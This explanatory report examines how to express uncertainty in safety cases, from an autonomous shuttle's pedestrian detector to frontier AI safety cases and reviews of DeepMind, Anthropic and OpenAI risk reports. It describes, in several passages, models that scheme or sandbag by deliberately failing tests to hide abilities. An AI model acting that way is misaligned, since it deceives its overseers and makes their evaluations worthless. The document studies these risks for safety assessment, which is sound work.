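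Using different systems reduces the problem but does not guarantee independence. For example, two networks of different designs may have learned from the same photographs. The traffic-sign study gives direct evidence that errors can share a cause. The network's errors within a series were strongly related because conditions such as haze changed slowly or not at all.

The share of misses a monitor fails to flag also depends on the kind of mistake the detector makes. Engineers often create misses artificially because real ones are rare. A monitor might catch 95% of misses caused by darkness or fog but none of those in which the detector confidently mistakes a wheelchair user for a bin. A test that used only darkness and fog would show that the monitor fails to flag 5% of misses. If confident mistakes are 10% of all misses, it actually fails to flag 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. If they are 20%, it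 fails to flag 24%, which is outside the range in the first example.

### Conditions missing from the tests

Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) traces the uncertainty in these safety arguments to the complexity of both the task and the learned model. Engineers cannot list everything that may happen on a town street, whatever software controls the car. If that software includes a large neural network, they also cannot work out from the network's design how it will respond.

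*What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) uses this account to separate the problems specific to AI from those of any system in an open environment. Burton and Herd call for a careful definition of the inputs a model may meet. The later paper agrees but points out that conventional software operating on the same street needs one too. Arguments about training data are specific to AI, such as those about whether the labels are right, the mix of classes is suitable and the data cover the possible inputs.

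Gaps in coverage can outweigh everything the engineers have measured. Return to the shuttle's 20 to 240 dangerous misses per million kilometres, and suppose that 1% of encounters are of a kind that no test contained. If the engineers can say nothing about these encounters, they must allow for the possibility that the detector misses every one and the monitor stays silent each time. The highest rate is then

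0.2 × (0.99 × 0.006 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 × 1) = 0.0022 per km

This is about 2,200 per million kilometres, nine times the earlier maximum, and the untested 1% accounts for nearly 90% of it. Further tests with ordinary pedestrians would hardly change the figure, but an afternoon of tests with wheelchair users might reduce it greatly. A reliable check that recognises unfamiliar conditions and slows the shuttle down might do the same.

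The assumption that every untested encounter ends in a dangerous miss is extreme, and engineers may have good reasons to reject it. For example, a lidar that responds to any solid object may not need to recognise a wheelchair. But engineers who reject the assumption have to state their reason in the safety case, where an inspector can challenge it. If they instead use a single miss rate from the test set, they implicitly assume that the detector does as well on the untested 1% as on everything else.

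### What the rules require

Standards for road vehicles leave engineers free to choose how they represent uncertainty. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, as when a camera works as designed but cannot see through fog. An earlier edition (ISO, 2019) defined its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from such limitations or from foreseeable misuse. Gansch and Adee explain that the standard deals with uncertainty by requiring developers to sufficiently reduce unknown unsafe scenarios. According to Adee and colleagues, the 2019 edition lists factors to consider but gives no concrete method for modelling them.

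ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI in road vehicles, where the arguments about datasets become important. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators, the kind of measure that the traffic-cone monitor calculates. Each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and belongs to a particular claim in the safety case. Some count past harm, such as accidents, while others give early warning. A measurement that crosses its threshold is evidence against the claim.

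The United Nations rules of June 2026 call for a documented safety case, but neither they nor the three standards appear to prescribe a way to represent uncertainty, such as single probabilities, ranges or belief functions. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues point out that developers can use UL 4600's indicators with ordinary probabilities, belief functions or subjective logic.

This freedom is reasonable while the methods are still changing, but it lets a developer choose the representation that makes a system look best. If the limit is 150 dangerous misses per million kilometres, the shuttle passes on its best estimate of 100 but fails on the upper end of its range, 240, although both figures come from the same evidence. An inspector therefore has to decide which figure the limit applies to before seeing the results.

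## Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI, 2024–2026

An inspector can set a limit for the shuttle in advance because she knows its job and route. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, have no fixed job, and the same model may write software, answer medical questions and help run a company's computers. Even so, developers and outside researchers have been adapting safety cases to these models since 2024.

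In March 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues described several arguments a developer could make for a model's safety. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot cause the harm in question. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause the harm but claims that safeguards would prevent it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that people can rely on the model not to cause the harm even though it could. Inability arguments suit weaker models. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) expected developers to need the other kinds as capabilities grew.

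### Why the older methods transfer poorly

Makers of aircraft, trains and reactors build to a detailed specification, which helps them list in advance how each part could fail. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with large AI models, which developers train on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, before discovering what the models can do. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may be unable to keep that model fixed after approval, because the supplier can update it without notice.

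The shuttle's engineers could estimate how many pedestrians it would miss per kilometre by multiplying the number of pedestrians per kilometre by the chance of missing one. Nobody has a comparable count for a general-purpose model, because people keep finding new uses for it.

Operating records also help less. By the rule of three, three billion requests without a catastrophe would give 95% confidence that fewer than one request in a billion causes one. A popular model might reach that total, but at a billion requests a day, a rate of one in a billion would still mean an average of one catastrophe a day. Most of the requests would also be harmless questions, which provide little evidence of what the model would do with access to a power grid.

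Unlike a brake, a language model can also sometimes recognise that it is being tested. It might then behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The usual inference from test results to behaviour in later use assumes that neither happens.

### Putting numbers on a seven-day deadline

Barrett and colleagues applied Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 to a template inability argument about cyberattacks, which Arthur Goemans and colleagues had published in 2024. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that do not exist yet, so part of the template relies on noticing new attacks and withdrawing the model quickly. Barrett and colleagues expanded this part into a claim that the whole process would take at most seven days. They gave each element an invented confidence for illustration.

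| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence that the evidence is suitable | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new kind of attack within 1 day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within 5 days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The company takes the model offline within 1 day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The deadline also depends on the three stages following one another without delay, to which they gave 0.8. Multiplying everything gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or 0.17. If the elements may be related in any way, the guaranteed confidence is zero, because the seven doubts add up to 1.5. (The paper lists independence among the assumptions of this second method, but the limit holds without it.)

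Each of the seven numbers would have to be about 99.3% for this fragment to reach 95% by either method. The published arguments that Diemert and Weber counted had 370 elements on average, and at that size multiplication would require about 99.99% for each element. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify figures this high for forecasts about people, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model within a day.

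The 17% is the probability that this particular argument holds from start to finish, not the probability that the company would meet the deadline. The calculation treats every subclaim as necessary, but the company could meet the deadline even if one were false. If staff noticed an attack after two days and revised the safety case in three, the first subclaim would be false, but the model could still be offline within a week.

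To supply the numbers, Barrett and colleagues chose the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. They had no time to recruit experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and told each to play a role such as macroeconomist or policy analyst. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the template was justified. Its estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of the doubts and 19% for the eighth, that the model might scheme. Ten repetitions gave similar answers, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

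This consistency lets a third party reproduce the estimates, which Barrett and colleagues present as an advantage. But it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because fifty copies of one model share its training data and its mistakes. The method also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, so a copy whose answers stayed the same counted for more than one whose answers improved in response to the others. The forecasting questions had known answers, but nobody has checked whether the 71% doubt about monitoring was justified.

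They also propose a score for deciding which doubts to investigate first. It adds the probability that a doubt is justified to the confidence gained by refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort. With equal weights and before the division, a doubt that is certainly justified but makes no difference to the top claim scores 1, while a doubt with a 50% chance of being justified and an effect of 0.4 on confidence in that claim scores 0.9. A team using this score should therefore set aside doubts that hardly affect the conclusion before ranking the rest.

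Their recommendations do not depend on these figures. They advise developers to use structured methods such as Assurance 2.0, mainly because the process improves the argument, and to have outsiders look for defeaters. They call for common guidelines on assessing confidence, since they knew of none for frontier AI. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are better for comparing versions of an argument than for deciding whether to release a model. They also suggest putting the probability inside the claim, for example by arguing that the chance of losses above a stated sum is at most a stated percentage.

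### How much a test result should count

High confidence after a test may owe little to the test if the assessor was confident already. Confirmation measures separate the two. A common one is the logarithm of how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which I. J. Good called the weight of evidence:

weight = log₂ [P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)]

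With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit doubles the odds. (Keynes had used "weight" for the amount of evidence, whichever way it points.)

Suppose the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model without the ability always fails a certain test, and a model with it fails 25% of the time. A failure is then four times as likely if the claim is true, which is a weight of 2 bits. A failure raises an assessor's confidence from 50% to 80%, or from 90% to 97%. Failing ten independent tests of this kind would give 20 bits, a factor of about a million.

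Suppose a model with the ability being tested has an even chance of hiding it by deliberately failing every test. However many tests the model fails, that record is at least half as likely if it has the ability as if it lacks it. The weight of this evidence can therefore never exceed 1 bit, and an assessor who started out 90% confident that the model lacks the ability cannot get past about 95%. To go further, the developer needs evidence that the model is not hiding the ability.

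Test results can carry little evidential weight even without deception. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two hypotheses, that a model produces harmful output in one trial in 1,000 or in one in 2,000. If 520 trials produce no harmful output, the evidence favours the lower rate by only 0.375 bits, enough to raise an assessor's confidence in that rate from 50% to 56%. One harmful output among the 520 would instead favour the higher rate by 0.625 bits and reduce confidence in the lower rate from 50% to 39%. Results that share a cause add even less, and *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes how their combined weight levels off as they accumulate.

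In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, the covert pursuit of aims that developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation. It used test results to argue that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro did not meet these conditions.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. For each claim in the safety case, the reviewers asked whether they would expect the evidence more if the claim were true than if it were false, and graded the answer on a five-step scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. The evidence moderately confirmed narrow claims about how the model performed on DeepMind's tests. It only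 weakly confirmed the claims the safety argument needs, that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

One reason is that the tests overlapped. DeepMind ran eleven tests of situational awareness, but nine examined much the same behaviour, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test contributed half a bit of evidence, eleven would multiply the odds of the claim by 45, and three by less than 3. The model might also do better in real use, where it could have memory, other software or more background information than in the tests.

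A reader who already had good reasons to think this model could not scheme effectively may still think so after the review, because weak confirmation does not mean that the claim is probably false. But that reader cannot cite the tests as the main reason.

The reviewers also challenged the premise that people under ordinary supervision cannot cause severe harm. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, even though nobody had concealed anything. Their other main example, a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm of $1 billion in losses. The CrowdStrike case is enough to show that the premise needs more support than DeepMind gave it.

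The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias. They also judged the argument as a basis for deciding to deploy the system, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or only as research.

### How laboratories and reviewers describe risk

Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes a fuller version of that conclusion, in which the models pose no "significant risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to catastrophe. Readers who interpret "significant" differently could disagree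 about both how much risk the claim rules out and how large a contribution it covers.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted. (A misaligned model has aims that conflict with its developers' intentions.) Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides this conclusion into smaller claims. One is that undiscovered severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". Four lines of argument support this claim, each with the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

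The whole can have a stronger grade than each of the four lines only if the lines are at least partly independent, whatever probabilities the grades stand for. A reviewer who has only verbal grades cannot calculate how much independence is needed.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review but made no redactions.

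A reviewer's best guess can be that the risk is low even if she seriously doubts the evidence, and that doubt can account for most of the risk, as it did for the assessor in the first section. Suppose she is 90% sure that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the evidence is misleading and the risk is 10%. Her best guess is 0.1%, but her overall probability of catastrophe is about 1.1% a year.

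METR has also assessed the conclusion separately from its support when reviewing the risk that AI will automate research and development. In its original review of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported a rating of "very low". In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

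In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged the difficulty of making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning continues. This is an earlier stage than for a shuttle, which needs approval only before it carries passengers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

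### A word, a number or a range

If a regulator accepts at most a 1% annual risk of catastrophe, a developer who calls the risk "low" without defining the word has not claimed to meet that limit. One reader may take "low" to mean one in 50 and another one in 10,000, so they can agree with the report and still disagree about whether to approve the model. Nobody can calculate whether ten "low" risks are low together either, because words can't be added. Verbal ratings still influence large decisions. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Anthropic cited its risk report in arguing that it need not pause its most capable models while its safeguards held.

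A developer who writes "0.5%" has claimed to meet the limit, and critics can ask where the figure came from. But a year without a catastrophe barely tests the figure. Such a year is 99.5% likely if the figure is right and 95% likely if the true risk is 5%, so it provides only 0.07 bits of evidence for the lower figure over the higher one. Like any single probability, the figure also does not show how much evidence supports it.

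A developer who gives the risk as 0.1% to 5% admits that the evidence does not show whether the model meets the limit. The regulator can then ask for more evidence or stronger safeguards. The developer has also claimed that the risk is no higher than 5%, and a reviewer can ask for the evidence behind that claim.

### Are numbers worth having here?

Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Barrett and colleagues write that each additional uncertain claim lowers the calculated confidence, so a thorough argument can score worse than a careless one.

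The reviewers of DeepMind's case published grades instead of probabilities because the probabilities would have been highly subjective, the test results overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but did not find its outputs directly useful.

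Supporters of numerical estimates can reply that verbal grades depend on the same subjective judgements and give critics less to check. A reviewer who calls a result weak confirmation must already have judged how likely that result would be if the claim were false. Calculation also shows how small doubts add up over a long argument, which is easy to miss when they are described only in words.

Another view is that the people who approve a model need to understand the safety argument more than they need a number. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that time pressure and AI-written documents could produce safety cases that nobody properly understands. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict how the system will behave, and challenge and revise the reasoning.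 They have designed tests for this but not yet tried them. They also worked through an example in which a fictional robot maker wants to use an AI coding agent, and found that frontier developers do not currently supply safety cases that such a customer could build into its own.

The objections to numbers apply most strongly to single figures. Reviewers who cannot defend a likelihood ratio of exactly 2 may be able to defend a range from 1.2 to 3, which would raise 50% confidence to between 55% and 75%. But a range would not show whether the tests measure the right thing. If the reviewers also cannot rule out that a capable model would always hide its abilities, the lower end of the range falls to about 1, where the test results would leave confidence unchanged.
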